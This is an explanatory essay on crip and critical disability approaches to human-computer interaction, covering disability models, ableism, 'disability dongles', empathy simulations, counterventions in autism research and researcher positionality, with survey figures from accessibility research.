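# Crip and critical disability approaches to human-computer interaction, and what they change in AI design

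## What do "crip" and "critical disability" mean, and how did they enter computing research?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. Crip HCI is a strand of this research that treats disability as a political condition and a source of knowledge. HCI researchers have mostly treated disability as a technical problem. If some users cannot see a screen or hold a mouse, engineers build them another way to use the computer. Crip HCI researchers think this approach starts too late, after somebody has already decided who counts as disabled and what the problem is. Their ideas come largely from outside computing, from disability activism and the scholarship that grew out of it. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a recent attempt to bring the approach to artificial intelligence, cites the World Health Organization's estimate that around 1.3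 billion people, about 16% of humanity, have significant disabilities.

### One staircase, several models

A woman in a wheelchair cannot get into a public library because its only entrance is at the top of ten steps. On the medical model of disability, she is kept out by her legs. Disability is a defect in a person, to be treated with surgery, physiotherapy, or perhaps a wheelchair that climbs. On the social model, she is kept out by the steps. Her legs are an *impairment*, a fact about her body. Her *disability* is the exclusion caused by how the town built its library, and a ramp would end it.

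British activists and academics pressed for the social model from the 1970s on, while a similar shift in the United States was called "independent living". Mankoff, Hayes and Kasnitz (2010), in *Disability Studies as a Source of Critical Inquiry for the Field of Assistive Technology*, illustrate the model's distinction between impairment and disability with deafness, which is an impairment anywhere but may not be a disability in a town where everybody signs.

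Both models have their uses. Mankoff and colleagues grant that the medical model is practical for engineers because it gives them limits they can measure and then push back. Screen readers and typing aids follow naturally from it. But a person with an impairment may end up handing her decisions to whoever is treating her. The social model is weakest on the body itself. If the woman at the library is also in constant pain, a ramp won't relieve it, and a theory that attributes all of her disability to society has little to offer her. It may even make it harder for her to ask for treatment.

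Critical disability studies is scholarship on how power, institutions and norms decide who counts as disabled. Its practitioners object to an assumption that the two older models can share, that normality is the goal. The doctor wants to repair the woman so that she is like other visitors, and the reformer wants to arrange things so that her wheelchair stops mattering. A critical scholar would ask why the library's architect imagined a visitor who could climb steps, and, if the ramp goes round the back beside the bins, who thought that was good enough. The scholar would also ask which official decides, and on what form, that she is disabled enough to park by the door, and whether she might value things in her life as a wheelchair user, such as a community, a shared culture or some pride, that both the cure and the ramp ignore.

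None of this requires abandoning the older models. Mankoff and colleagues recommend keeping several, for example medical models for physical pain and critical and cultural models for social suffering. That seems right, and it helps prevent the common misreading that anyone who objects to "fixing" disabled people must also object to painkillers.

Software can disable people, as a staircase can. Mankoff and colleagues remark that a person who designs a program is, in some sense, defining who is disabled with respect to it. For example, an online form that times out after a minute makes slow typing a disability for the people who use it.

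### Ableism and compulsory able-bodiedness

Ableism means treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard and others as lesser, with or without ill will. Mankoff and colleagues find it in tools that teach autistic children to communicate as non-autistic people do, and they include some of their own work in the criticism. They suggest that designers also build tools to help classmates approach an autistic child in ways that suit that child.

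In his 2006 book *Crip Theory*, the literary scholar Robert McRuer called the pressure behind such tools compulsory able-bodiedness, which Tang and colleagues explain as the socially enforced expectation that people match an able-bodied ideal or risk marginalisation. Adapting an argument that queer theorists had made about heterosexuality, McRuer treats being able-bodied as a demand that people have to keep meeting, even though it looks like a natural state. An office worker with arthritis meets this demand when she takes the stairs in pain so that her colleagues won't start to wonder about her. The pressure to do so is distinct from ableism, which ranks her below her colleagues if they find out.

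### Crip as a name and as a verb

"Crip" is short for "cripple". Mills and Sanchez (2023), in *Crip Authorship*, trace the short form to the early twentieth century and say disability activists reclaimed it more recently. It signals community membership and a political stance, but it has no legal definition under which someone could claim a benefit or sue. Hamraie and Fritsch (2019), in *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, describe the stance as "non-compliant, anti-assimilationist" and disability as "a desirable part of the world". This goes well beyond asking for equal treatment. While a reformer wants to get a disabled woman into a library with as little fuss as possible, a crip thinker questions why the library had to be changed before she could enter and who will be expected to be grateful for the ramp.

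To crip a practice is to expose its assumptions of normality and rebuild it around disability. Mills and Sanchez give the example of *The Clearing* by the artist JJJJJerome Ellis, a book that transcribes an album of jazz, electronics and spoken word on which Ellis stutters. A conventional transcriber would probably remove the stutters. Ellis prints them as repeated letters and irregular gaps across the page. Each page stands for sixty seconds of sound, so a fluent reader has to decide what to do with the time. Ellis changes what a transcript is supposed to leave out, whereas putting a conventional transcript into Braille would only make it accessible to more readers.

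### Disabled people as makers

The *Crip Technoscience Manifesto* mainly argues that disabled people already make and alter technology, and that the usual story of experts inventing and disabled people receiving leaves this out. ("Technoscience" refers to science, technology and politics as shaping one another.) Hamraie and Fritsch use "disability technoscience" for mainstream design done *for* disabled people rather than with or by them. They cite Tikkun Olam Makers, an organisation that calls disabled people "need knowers" and non-disabled designers and engineers "solution experts".

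They counter that division of labour with many cases. Alice Loomer, a wheelchair user, wrote in 1982 that maintaining her own equipment with household items had kept her out of nursing homes. Ralf Hotchkiss, a disabled engineer, went to Nicaragua in the 1980s looking for better wheelchair designs and met four young men who shared one chair. It had broken in twenty places, and they had welded it back together stronger than before. He was still working with them decades later. Blind parents sew bells onto their children's clothes to keep track of them. A woman known as "Cindy", who had several amputations and the best rehabilitation equipment available, found little use for it and designed her own tools.

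Hamraie and Fritsch chose these cases to show that the expertise exists and that professionals overlook it, and the cases do show this. A handful of successes is poor evidence, though, of how often home-made devices beat professional ones. Loomer herself thought she might have "failed as often as I succeeded", but she argued that she ended up with equipment that fitted her and that she knew how to mend.

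The claim about makers is one of four commitments in the manifesto. The others are interdependence (the view that people, tools and surroundings make access jointly), disability justice, and what Hamraie and Fritsch call access as friction. Two responses to stairs illustrate friction, the least familiar of the four. In one, activists left their wheelchairs and crutches behind and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol. In the other, Luke Anderson, a structural engineer in Toronto who was tired of shops he could not enter, built thirteen portable wooden ramps in 2011, stencilled a web address on them and gave them to businesses in his neighbourhood. Because the ramps are temporary, they don't have to follow the building code or have a permit. By 2019 the foundation that grew out of this had distributed more than 1,200. The ramps let wheelchair users into shops and also make it obvious to passers-by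 that those shops lack a proper ramp.

Hamraie and Fritsch argue for using technology that gives disabled people access, but they call it "non-innocent" because much of it came out of military research and colonial trade. They also defend refusing technology, as disabled people often do when a device causes pain or exists mainly to make non-disabled people more comfortable.

### What disability justice adds

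Disability justice is a movement framework, begun by disabled activists of colour and queer activists, that links ableism to other forms of oppression and stresses leadership by those most affected. Hamraie and Fritsch draw it largely from Sins Invalid, a performance collective led by queer and disabled people of colour. Its advocates object to disability rights, or at least to stopping there. They argue that legal rights use standard accommodations and checklists to bring disabled people into institutions that other people built around white, middle-class, productive lives. A ramp at a private clinic, for example, does nothing for a wheelchair user without insurance. Sins Invalid also holds that people have worth whether or not they are productive, which challenges the practice of justifying assistive technology by the number of people it returns to work.

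These principles affect whom researchers study and how. In *Dreaming Disability Justice in HCI*, Sum, Alharbi and colleagues (2022) argue that even justice-minded work in the field tends to look at one kind of oppression at a time, race only or disability only, and so misses people who live with several. The leadership principle is harder to apply. In *Disability, Differences, and Diversity*, Verma, Barbareschi and colleagues (2026) still list how methods could put it into practice as an open question, and observe that HCI projects often use disabled people as testers rather than co-designers.

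### The dispute over the word

Many disabled people reject the word "crip". Strangers have shouted it at some of them, and hearing from scholars that it now names a theory does not help much.

Another objection is that reclaiming "crip" takes privilege. It is easier to reclaim a slur from a university post than from a care home, and easier to take pride in disability when it was not caused by a bomb or a lack of clean water. Hamraie and Fritsch acknowledge this, quoting the disability scholar Helen Meekosha, who worried that pride can make it "difficult to acknowledge the overwhelming suffering" that war, poverty and colonisation cause. Mills and Sanchez met a version of the problem while editing their book. Some contributors did not have the legal right to sign the publisher's contract, or even to choose without a guardian's consent whether their names would appear. People can refuse to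 assimilate only if they are offered the chance, and the editors concede that some "do not have the choice to oppose assimilation".

People who use the word "crip" say that it names a politics and that nobody has to accept it as a personal label. The writers in *Crip Authorship* also use blind, deaf, autistic, chronically ill and mad, as the subject requires. Mankoff and colleagues describe an older disagreement among disabled people over "person with a disability", the American standard, and "disabled people", the British one. Some prefer the British term because it presents disability as something society does to a person rather than something the person has.

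Hamraie and Fritsch acknowledge their privilege as English-speaking North American scholars and commit to following the leadership of Black, brown and Indigenous disabled people. They add that crip ingenuity does not depend on pride, citing Safwan Harb, a disabled Syrian refugee who built an accessible scooter from found materials so that he and his family could get around the unpaved streets of their camp.

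The reply about vocabulary is good as long as scholars follow it and do not apply the word "crip" to other people. The Harb example comes close to doing that, because "crip" is Hamraie and Fritsch's description of what he made, and they do not report how he described it. On privilege, a commitment to other people's leadership is a promise, which can be assessed by looking at who runs the projects.

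### From activism to computing

Some computing researchers specialized in disability long before the terms "crip" and "critical disability" reached the field. Williams, Ringland and colleagues (2021), in *Articulations toward a crip HCI*, note that some of the earliest disability papers from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the discipline's main professional body, simulated the logistics of handling patients in residential facilities. From 1972 to 2003 the ACM had a special interest group on "Computers and the Physically Handicapped", which worked on adapting computers for physically disabled people in the workplace. The group then became SIGACCESS, which considered a wider range of disabilities but continued to emphasize professional life.

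In October 2010 Mankoff and colleagues presented their paper at ASSETS, the SIGACCESS conference. SIGACCESS now credits them with being the first to bridge assistive-technology research and critical disability studies. Ten years later Spiel, Gerling and colleagues (2020), including Mankoff, organised a workshop for CHI, the largest HCI conference, under the old disability-movement slogan *Nothing About Us Without Us*. Its aim was to review the field since that paper and the obstacles that keep disabled scholars at its margins. In 2021 Williams and colleagues set out an approach they called crip HCI in the ACM magazine *Interactions*, asking researchers to account for their own part in what they study. Christoph Becker, Laura Forlano and five others organised a CHI 2026 workshop for 14 April, "Crip HCI: Cyborg Perspectives on Disability Justice", for disabled researchers who want to connect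 the design of cyborg technologies with what people learn from living with them.

The intended audience changed over those sixteen years. Mankoff and colleagues, two of whom identified as disabled, were mainly asking assistive-technology researchers to read work from disability studies. In *Living Disability Theory* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2020), three accessibility researchers and a disability studies scholar analysed their own experiences of having their disabilities misunderstood. The 2026 organisers addressed disabled researchers directly.

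The group doing this work is still small. Rua Mae Williams, now at Purdue University, contributed to the 2020 workshop, the 2021 article, the 2022 workshop on disability justice and the 2026 workshop, which was one of 69 listed for CHI that year. Workshops are also a weak sign of influence, because a few committed people can keep a series going without changing how anyone else works. The participants know this, and *Challenging Ableism* (2024), a reflection on the 2022 workshop, renews the call for disability justice while acknowledging the limits on practising it inside universities and companies. It cites a March 2024 post by Williams saying that academics are "rightfully criticized" for co-opting disability justice as a mere theoretical contribution.

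These ideas reached AI research late. Tang and colleagues presented *Cripping AI* in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They credit crip theory with shaping assistive technology, and describe how to centre disabled people's experience in AI development as a still "exploratory" question.

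## What do crip scholars say goes wrong in ordinary accessibility research?

Accessibility research is the part of HCI that aims to make technology disabled people can use. Crip scholars object less to single projects than to habits they see across the field, such as picking the wrong problem or asking the wrong people. A few bad projects can't establish a habit, so counts across many papers are useful evidence. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (Mack, McDonnell and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest count, surveying papers at the CHI and ASSETS conferences from 1994 to 2019.

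### What the field studies, and with whom

Mack and colleagues included every technical paper at ASSETS, an accessibility conference. CHI covers all of HCI, so there they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for terms such as "disability", "impaired" and "assistive technology". Two of them then removed false hits by hand, such as security papers about "access". This left 836 papers. For the 506 papers from 2010 onwards, three of the researchers also recorded which disability each was about, what it was for, how the study worked and who took part. They practised on shared batches first, and their agreement averaged 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was lowest, at 0.63, on what a paper was for.

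The table gives Mack and colleagues' figures for 2010 to 2019. A paper could count towards more than one group.

| Group the paper was about | Share of papers | Most common aim within the group | Median participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people | 43.5% | Digital access (48%) | 13 |
| People with motor or physical impairments | 14.2% | Digital access (40%) | 10 |
| Deaf and hard of hearing people | 11.3% | Communication (65%) | 28 |
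| People with cognitive impairments | 9.1% | Understanding users (37%) | 16 |
| Older adults | 8.9% | Understanding users (47%) | 15 |
| Autistic people | 6.1% | Behaviour change and understanding users (32% each) | 9 |
| People with intellectual or developmental disabilities | 2.8% | Independence (43%), then behaviour change (36%) | 11.5 |

Mack and colleagues suspect that blindness dominates accessibility research partly because of funding and partly because the problem looks concrete to engineers, who need to present what the computer shows in another form. Mental health and chronic illness hardly appear, and fewer than 1% of papers included people with more than one disability.

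Of the 477 papers with a user study, 90% included disabled or older participants, but only 10% described their method as participatory design or co-design, and some of those held a single session. In 8% of the papers, somebody else, usually a therapist, teacher or parent, spoke for the disabled person. This happened in 23% of the papers on autism and none of the papers on deaf people. About 14% compared disabled with non-disabled participants, often using the non-disabled group as the baseline.

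Mack and colleagues defend the small samples in accessibility research because researchers keep going back to the same small populations, and taking part can be hard work for somebody with a disease like ALS, which gradually paralyses the body.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for the years since 2019. *Bigger than the EAR BOX* (2026), a review of virtual and augmented reality research for deaf and hard of hearing people, still relies on the 2021 figures. *Assistive XR research for disability at ACM ASSETS* (2025) covers only 26 papers.

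In *The Three Praxes Framework*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) searched eleven HCI venues from 2011 to mid-2025 and found 605 papers on the social side of accessibility, such as stigma, identity and belonging. They analysed 90 of them closely. They point out that a count like Mack and colleagues' can show that a paper is about screen readers, but not whether the researchers treated the blind user as a customer, a partner or a subject of study.

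In those 90 papers, device builders, researchers who study families and carers, and theorists mostly worked separately. Some builders set out to challenge a social norm but then scored their device by how well its users conformed to it. Jang chose the papers for their theoretical richness, so the field as a whole probably uses theory less. Disability theory has entered the field since 2010, but judging by these papers, it has not changed much of what engineers build.

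### The disability dongle

In *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (2019), the disabled design activist Liz Jackson defined a disability dongle as an elegant, well-meant but useless answer to "a problem we never knew we had". She says she proposed the name as a joke.

Haptic shoes, which guide the wearer by vibrating, are the best-documented case. Anirudh Sharma, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs, began work in 2011 on a pair for blind people that became a product called Lechal. Its marketers complained that the white cane had "changed little in more than 100 years". *Disability Dongle* (2022), an essay by Jackson, Alex Haagaard and Rua Mae Williams on CASTAC's anthropology blog, argues that the cane has lasted because it is reliable and fairly cheap and does what blind people need. A few months after Lechal's launch, students at the University of Texas were on the news for inventing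 a vibrating shoe. Two more companies announced versions in 2021, one of them priced at €3,200. Lechal is no longer sold on Amazon or Best Buy. Its verified Amazon reviews averaged 2.5 out of 5, and one buyer could not get the insoles to navigate at all.

The two later companies did talk to blind people. One has a visually impaired partner, and it says in its publicity that disabled people took part at every stage. Jackson and her co-authors still object that the designer has the idea first, then chooses which disabled people to ask and which of their answers matter. That is a fair warning about consultation, but if a shoe made with a visually impaired partner is still a dongle, it is not clear what wouldn't be. A better test would be whether blind people buy the shoes and are still wearing them a year later.

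The stair-climbing wheelchair, another standard example, fits the definition rather badly, because wheelchair users already knew they had a problem with stairs. They are annoyed that engineers put the solution in the chair rather than at the stairs. In The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry's Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn*, a disabled writer looks at one that costs $40,536 and wonders whether it would fit in a Nissan Versa. When Jackson drew attention to one of these machines on Twitter in March 2022, the writer Ani Kayode Somtochukwu captioned the picture "machine nobody asked for" and added an arrow pointing to the ramp beside the stairs.

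Hamraie's chapter *Crip Making*, in *Crip Authorship*, lists stair-climbing wheelchairs and sign language gloves among disability dongles, but also observes that disabled people often adopt imperfect or uncomfortable tools while criticising them. Some wheelchair users would presumably accept a stair-climbing wheelchair where there is no ramp and no prospect of one.

### Blindfolds and empathy

Designers sometimes put on a blindfold to try to understand blind people. One of the Texas students wore one to demonstrate her shoe, and told ABC News it would be great "if someone were to wear these shoes besides me". In 2017 three elementary school students won a competition to help an imaginary blind student get around a classroom. The organisers announced the winners on Twitter with a picture that had no text description, so a blind person could not tell what it showed.

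A sighted designer who wears a blindfold simulates only the first ten minutes of blindness. The designer stumbles, gets frightened, and may well conclude that blind people need a machine to steer them. The exercise teaches the designer nothing about what blindness is like for someone who has used a cane for twenty years.

Cynthia Bennett, a blind HCI researcher, and Daniela Rosner published the fuller argument against empathy exercises in 2019. Bennett's dissertation, *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design* (2020), discusses two cases from industry. Designers used simulation for a voting booth and personas, or invented profiles of typical users, for a project called Adapt-o-Pack. She argues that exercises like these displace disabled people in three ways. Designers deny disabled people's authority about their own experience, and they turn the disabled "user" into a spectacle. They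 also come to think of designers as non-disabled and of disabled people as non-designers, which separates the two groups that the exercise was meant to bring closer.

Bennett opens with a story about a vegetable peeler. The kitchenware company OXO says its founder, Sam Farber, created its thick-handled peeler because his wife struggled with a metal one. Accessibility lecturers love this story, and Bennett told it herself for years. Then Jackson interviewed the wife, Betsey Farber, a retired architect with arthritis. She expected to go down in history for her arthritis rather than for "having the conceptual idea of making these comfortable for your hand". The peeler is excellent, and the Museum of Modern Art has one, but that doesn't answer Bennett's criticism, which is about who gets the credit and the authority.

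Published studies seem to replace disabled people outright fairly rarely. Mack and colleagues found that 47 user-study papers, about one in ten, had no disabled or older participants. In 18 of these, specialists or carers stood in for them. Six others recruited non-disabled people, for example to take part in a disability simulation or to test a device meant for disabled people. Bennett's cases come from industry, where the practice may be more common but nobody seems to have counted it.

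The assumption that disabled people don't design carries over to research. They test the prototype after somebody else has decided what to build. In the CASTAC essay, Jackson compares titles like "user-expert" and "co-designer" with "student-athlete", a term American college sport adopted in 1964 to avoid owing players workers' compensation. She suspects that people with hyphenated titles are seldom paid for the role named after the hyphen.

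She also says that a Cornell lab published a paper connected with ASSETS in late 2021 that used her dongle idea without citing her. Two of its authors then told her they were sorry not to have had "the opportunity to quote your work". She asked the conference for a retraction.

### Technoableism

Ashley Shew, a disabled philosopher of technology, uses "technoableism" for the belief that technology should fix or erase disability. This belief can do more harm than a device nobody uses, and a device can express it even when it works exactly as intended.

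In 2019 the New York Times reported on Stanford researchers who were exploring whether Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in display, could help teach autistic children to make eye contact and recognise emotions. Even if this worked, Shew would still object to the aim, which is to change the children because other people find them odd.

Behaviour change appears to be an unusually common aim in work on autism. Mack and colleagues found that it was a goal of 7.7% of all the papers they reviewed, but of 32% of those on autism (10 of 31) and 36% of those on intellectual or developmental disability (5 of 14). The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, because the groups are small and the coders agreed least about aims. The aim is clear in the content of the papers, though. One app, MOSOCO, prompted autistic students with advice such as "smile if somebody looks at you" and "don't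 stare". Mack and colleagues observe that autistic people have repeatedly said they neither want nor need to change their behaviour to make others comfortable.

Other reviewers reached similar conclusions from different sets of papers. Spiel and colleagues (2019) read 185 papers on technologies for autistic children and found that most set out to correct the child. Williams and Gilbert (2020), in *Perseverations of the Academy*, found that wearable devices for autism mainly provided social skills training. They link the surge of interest in autism research to a US law, the Combating Autism Act.

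In *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, Hundt, Miranda and colleagues (2024) compared existing reviews of research on robots for autistic people with a ranking of autistic people's own research priorities. The research focused mainly on getting autistic people to conform to non-autistic norms, a goal that ranked 24th out of 25 among those priorities.

### Counterventions

Williams, Boyd and Gilbert (2023) propose another way of working in *Counterventions*. One of them, LouAnne Boyd, had built intervention technology herself. As an example of a parent speaking for an autistic child, Mack and colleagues cite a study by Boyd and others in which a mother says her son "doesn't know how close to get" to people. In *Prefigurative Politics and Passionate Witnessing*, a paper about researchers holding one another accountable for the effects of their work on marginalised people, Williams and Boyd (2019)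 had already described how they came to work together.

*Counterventions* begins with the assumption in clinical intervention research that intervening is urgent, necessary and curative. In the eye-contact project, urgency would mean starting while the child is young, probably before anybody can ask the child's opinion. Necessity would mean that a child without the training will struggle to find friends or work. Curative would mean that the project succeeds when the child behaves less autistically. The researchers never test these assumptions, because they have already built them into the choice of what to measure. If they measure seconds of eye contact, a child who makes more of it counts as a success even if the child hates it.

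The three authors then give earlier autism projects a "reparative" reading, a term from the literary theorist Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, who contrasted it with reading to expose what is wrong with a text. A reparative reader looks for something worth keeping in a flawed project. For example, a sensor might warn an autistic boy when he is standing too close to somebody. A hostile critic would consider only the warning, but a reparative reader might notice that the sensor measures the distance between two people, either of whom could move, and that it could be used just as well to let a classmate know that the boy would like more room.

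From these readings they propose the countervention, a project that deliberately contests the usual approach. It gives participants and their community priority in choosing the research question, designing how people interact with the device, and deciding what the results mean. Autistic people planning the eye-contact project might say that looking away helps them listen, and ask for something that explains this to teachers. They might judge its success by how exhausted the child is at the end of a school day.

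*NeuroBridge* (2025) illustrates the change of target by using generative AI to help non-autistic people see a conversation from an autistic person's side. It draws on the "double empathy problem", the theory that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other. Mankoff and colleagues had already suggested tools for an autistic child's classmates in 2010. But whether a project is a countervention also depends on who chose the question and who judged the answer.

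The argument for counterventions rests on rereading old projects, so it doesn't establish that the new kind leaves autistic people better off. It also has to account for disagreement. For example, an autistic adult might want social skills training to rehearse for a job interview. I think the principles of *Counterventions* support giving it to her because she is the one asking, even if the interviewer's prejudice is what makes the rehearsal useful. The case of a small child is harder because somebody else nearly always does the asking.

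### What the ordinary work has going for it

Much accessibility work involves getting organisations to meet obligations they already have. In the United States, the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 banned discrimination against disabled people in federally funded programmes. A 1986 amendment, Section 508, called for guidelines on accessible electronic equipment, and HCI researchers held a panel on them at CHI in 1988. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended protection to businesses open to the public, but it has been applied unevenly to computing. The UN's disability convention covers equal access to the internet, and the European Accessibility Act has applied to many digital products and services since June 2025.

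All this is useful to a blind customer who can't log in to her bank's website. She can cite a written standard in a complaint, and the bank's engineers can look up what to change. A critique of normality won't help her log in, and the critics know this. Bennett reports that accessibility specialists, herself included, lament in private how hard it is to get powerful people in technology firms to meet even basic standards before a product comes out.

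Ordinary accessibility research has also produced things people use every day. People with motor disabilities controlled computers by voice decades before smart speakers, and the first electric toothbrushes were for people with tremors. Sometimes the ordinary and crip approaches are hard to tell apart. Kerb ramps let wheelchair users cross the road, but they also removed the edge that blind pedestrians used to tell where the road began. Hamraie recounts how disabled activists from both groups worked through the conflict and led the development of the raised yellow bumps that are now standard on kerb ramps.

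Defenders can also hold the critics to their own demand for usefulness. In Make4all's *Translating Accessibility Research Through Policy Work*, the director of an accessible-technology research centre quotes a US government research institute's view that knowledge nobody uses or adopts is "unhelpful". By that standard, many dongles would be unhelpful, but so would much theory. Jang and colleagues make a similar complaint, warning that critiques written in isolation may never lead to a device or a change in anybody's care.

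Technoableism is a poor description of the field as a whole. The most common aim in Mack and colleagues' survey was digital access (37% of papers), and a screen reader changes what the computer does without trying to change the blind person using it. The criticism does fit research on autism and intellectual disability, where the survey, the separate reviews and autistic people's own priorities all support it. The 18% of papers that aimed to increase independence are harder to judge. Crip scholars distrust independence as an ideal, but many disabled people want more of it, and the survey's labels don't show who chose that aim.

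The dongle criticism is harder to assess because no one has collected the relevant data. Researchers built something in 281 of the 506 papers, but Mack and colleagues did not record whether any disabled person was still using it a year later. Many research prototypes disappear in every branch of computing, and some of them teach people something, so a low rate of continued use would not be damning by itself. Somebody could collect the data fairly easily, since the list of papers is public.

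The defence barely weakens the complaint about who decides. A company can meet every guideline, and a laboratory can test its prototype with thirteen blind people, without giving any disabled person a say in whether the project was worth doing.

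## What changes when the researcher counts as part of the study?

An accessibility paper usually reports how many blind people took part, how old they were and how much they could see, but much less about the researchers who chose the question and decided which of the participants' remarks to print. *Articulations toward a crip HCI*, the 2021 article by Williams and colleagues, asks researchers to describe their own part in the study too. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers work within social and scholarly relations and cannot step outside them to look at disability. They add that HCI has changed paradigm several times, while its relationship to disabled people has often lagged behind.

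"Articulation" has a technical sense here. The sociologist Anselm Strauss, in a 1988 paper that Williams and colleagues cite, used the word for the work of fitting the parts of a project together. In a study with deaf participants, somebody has to book interpreters, persuade a deaf club to pass on the invitation and get the plan past an ethics board. Papers seldom describe this work, but it affects the results. For example, if the club's chairman invites only the members he considers reliable, the researchers won't hear from the others.

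An endnote, apparently by Tiago Guerreiro, one of the six, gives a real example. He seems to have written it about the people of a Lisbon foundation that works with blind people, who are described as "our favorite collaborators". "Our" includes four other researchers who share this way of working. Researchers with such a long relationship probably have a good idea of which questions are worth asking. They might also hesitate to publish something that would embarrass the foundation, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the relationship.

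### Situated knowledge

The philosophy behind counting the researcher as part of the study is older than crip HCI. In a 1988 essay, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge is *situated*, meaning that somebody gets it from a particular place, with particular instruments and interests. She was attacking the claim to see everything from nowhere, which she called the "god trick."

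Suppose a hearing researcher tests live captions by counting incorrect words. A deaf woman who relies on captions at work may care more about the delay, because by the time she has read a remark, her colleagues have changed the subject. The error rate is accurate and looks impersonal, but the researcher chose that measure without ever having had to break into a conversation while reading captions.

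Haraway argued that a situated claim can still be wrong, and that people can check it against what others see from other positions. She also warned against treating the views of people with less power as innocent, so the deaf woman's account needs examining as well. Shaowen Bardzell set out a feminist HCI in 2010. Williams and colleagues cite her work along with an essay by Merri Lisa Johnson and Robert McRuer on *cripistemology*, the knowledge that comes from living as a disabled person or in a disabled community.

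### Four researchers study themselves

In *Living Disability Theory* (2020), Hofmann et al. made themselves the participants. Megan Hofmann and Jennifer Mankoff started the work in late 2018 because their lives fit neither the medical nor the social model of disability. They brought in Cynthia Bennett and Devva Kasnitz, an anthropologist and a founder of the Society for Disability Studies.

They used duoethnography, a method in which researchers study each other's lives through conversation. Hofmann interviewed Bennett and Mankoff, Mankoff interviewed Kasnitz and Hofmann, and Bennett interviewed Hofmann. Afterwards they wrote down stories that the interviews had brought up and discussed them in regular meetings, which prompted more memories. They stopped when new stories no longer changed their themes.

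Many of the stories are about other people misreading a disability. Hofmann faints, sometimes at random and sometimes because of a noise or smell, and heat makes it worse. Doctors across the United States have not found the cause. Her university would not accept her doctor's loose diagnosis as grounds for an air-conditioned room, so she temporarily switched to a major whose students lived in a newer building.

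On buses, a driver who sees a cane may lower the ramp, which often sets off an alarm that can make Hofmann faint. So she hides her walking cane from the driver but makes sure passengers see it, since she may need a seat. Bennett, who is blind, needs her white cane to get around. One evening they were hurrying to Bennett's bus when the driver noticed the white cane and lowered the bus. Hofmann broke away to faint on a bench while Bennett ran to catch the bus. When they board together now, Bennett hides her cane and walks behind Hofmann.

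The trouble arises between two disabled people with different needs, so a study of only blind passengers, or only people who need the ramp, could easily have missed it. Accessibility researchers rarely recruit with such situations in mind.

Some of the stories are unflattering. Bennett, who is blind, hates unsolicited help. But when she walked with her friend Hofmann, who has a fainting disorder, she would clutch Hofmann's arm at any loud noise instead of trusting her to know what makes her faint. Writing the paper persuaded Bennett to try to stop. Being blind had not taught her what it is like to have a fainting disorder, which cautions against treating "lived experience" as a qualification that covers every disability.

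### The critic and the device builder

Rua Williams, an autistic scholar and activist, published criticism of wearable devices for autistic people, including sayWAT, which alerted autistic adults when their voices sounded flat. LouAnne Boyd, a former behaviour therapist, had built sayWAT. Williams and Boyd describe what happened in alternating first-person passages.

The adults who wore sayWAT got alerts constantly and decided to ignore them. They wanted help understanding other people's tone of voice. Boyd realised that she had built the device without asking them whether they wanted it. She went to hear Williams give a critical talk at the ASSETS conference, and then invited Williams to see her poster. The two later co-wrote *Counterventions*.

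Reviewers of Williams's qualifying exam called its disability studies perspective "hostile" and "biased", and asked for a "more dispassionate presentation". The projects Williams criticized assumed that autistic people ought to sound like everyone else, but they had passed without similar scrutiny. Williams and Boyd explain the difference with Haraway's "modest witness", a researcher whose reports pass as plain fact because nobody notices his perspective. They propose "passionate witnessing" instead, in which researchers openly state their perspective and what they care about, and treat this openness as part of rigor.

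Boyd did learn from a fairly ordinary trial that sayWAT was the wrong device. The participants ignored it, and she didn't need a theory of situated knowledge to notice. A conversation beforehand would have taken less effort, though, and a designer can learn from a trial that people don't want something without wondering why she hadn't asked them. The story of the partnership is less informative, because both people wanted it to work, and one such pair is little evidence of what usually happens when a researcher hears her work attacked at a conference.

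### Does this give up objectivity?

A researcher trained on controlled experiments will worry about a study like *Living Disability Theory*. Four friends and colleagues, one of whom was another's mentor, chose which memories to tell and then decided what they meant. They already believed that ableism runs through accessibility research, and they concluded that it does. Nobody else can repeat the study because it relies on their own memories.

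How much the researcher's background matters depends on the claim. The bus story is enough to show that a ramp alarm can shut out one disabled passenger while the ramp lets in another. Finding out how many passengers the alarm affects would require counting them, and the researcher's background would matter much less for that.

Hofmann et al. make the stronger claim that keeping a distance from the people one studies can itself cause bias, because the researcher loses details that would have corrected her. The sayWAT story supports this. But closeness also distorts findings, as disabled researchers have documented. The first author of *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what AI assistants do with information about their users' disabilities, uses a wheelchair and told most participants so early in the interview. They compared equipment with her, asked her questions and,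 the authors think, spoke more frankly about ableism than they would have to a more distant interviewer. When a question wasn't working, she sometimes offered an experience of her own, such as an assistant mentioning her typing speed in unrelated emails. A participant who then reported something similar may have been remembering it or agreeing with her. The authors acknowledge the risk of leading participants, and they credit the design ideas she tried out in the interviews to her rather than to the participants.

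Researchers can also be open about their anger. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024) examines how social computing research depicts neurodivergent people. The researchers admit that much of what they read "upset and enraged" them, and say that they applied their criteria as consistently as they could. Readers can check this by applying the same criteria to the same papers and seeing whether the answers change.

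### What changes during the study

First, the choice of research question changes. Kasnitz has a movement disorder that affects her hands and speech, and she works with a "revoicer", a person who repeats her words so that others can follow. She would like a better way to click a mouse, but the equipment she finds on sale, such as big pink buttons, is made for children or people with quadriplegia. She suspects that designers choose the most dramatic or most clearly defined impairments. If Kasnitz were on the team from the start, she could raise this before anyone built another such device.

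Participants may also be able to contradict what researchers write about them. *Using Real Names of Disabled Participant-Contributors to Practice Citational Justice in Accessibility* (2025) argues that calling people "research subjects" gives researchers the power to describe them in ways that may conflict with how they understand themselves. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) makes a similar argument about research on trans people. Two of its three authors are trans women who write about their own experience, which for one of them includes nearly a decade of moderating online communities.

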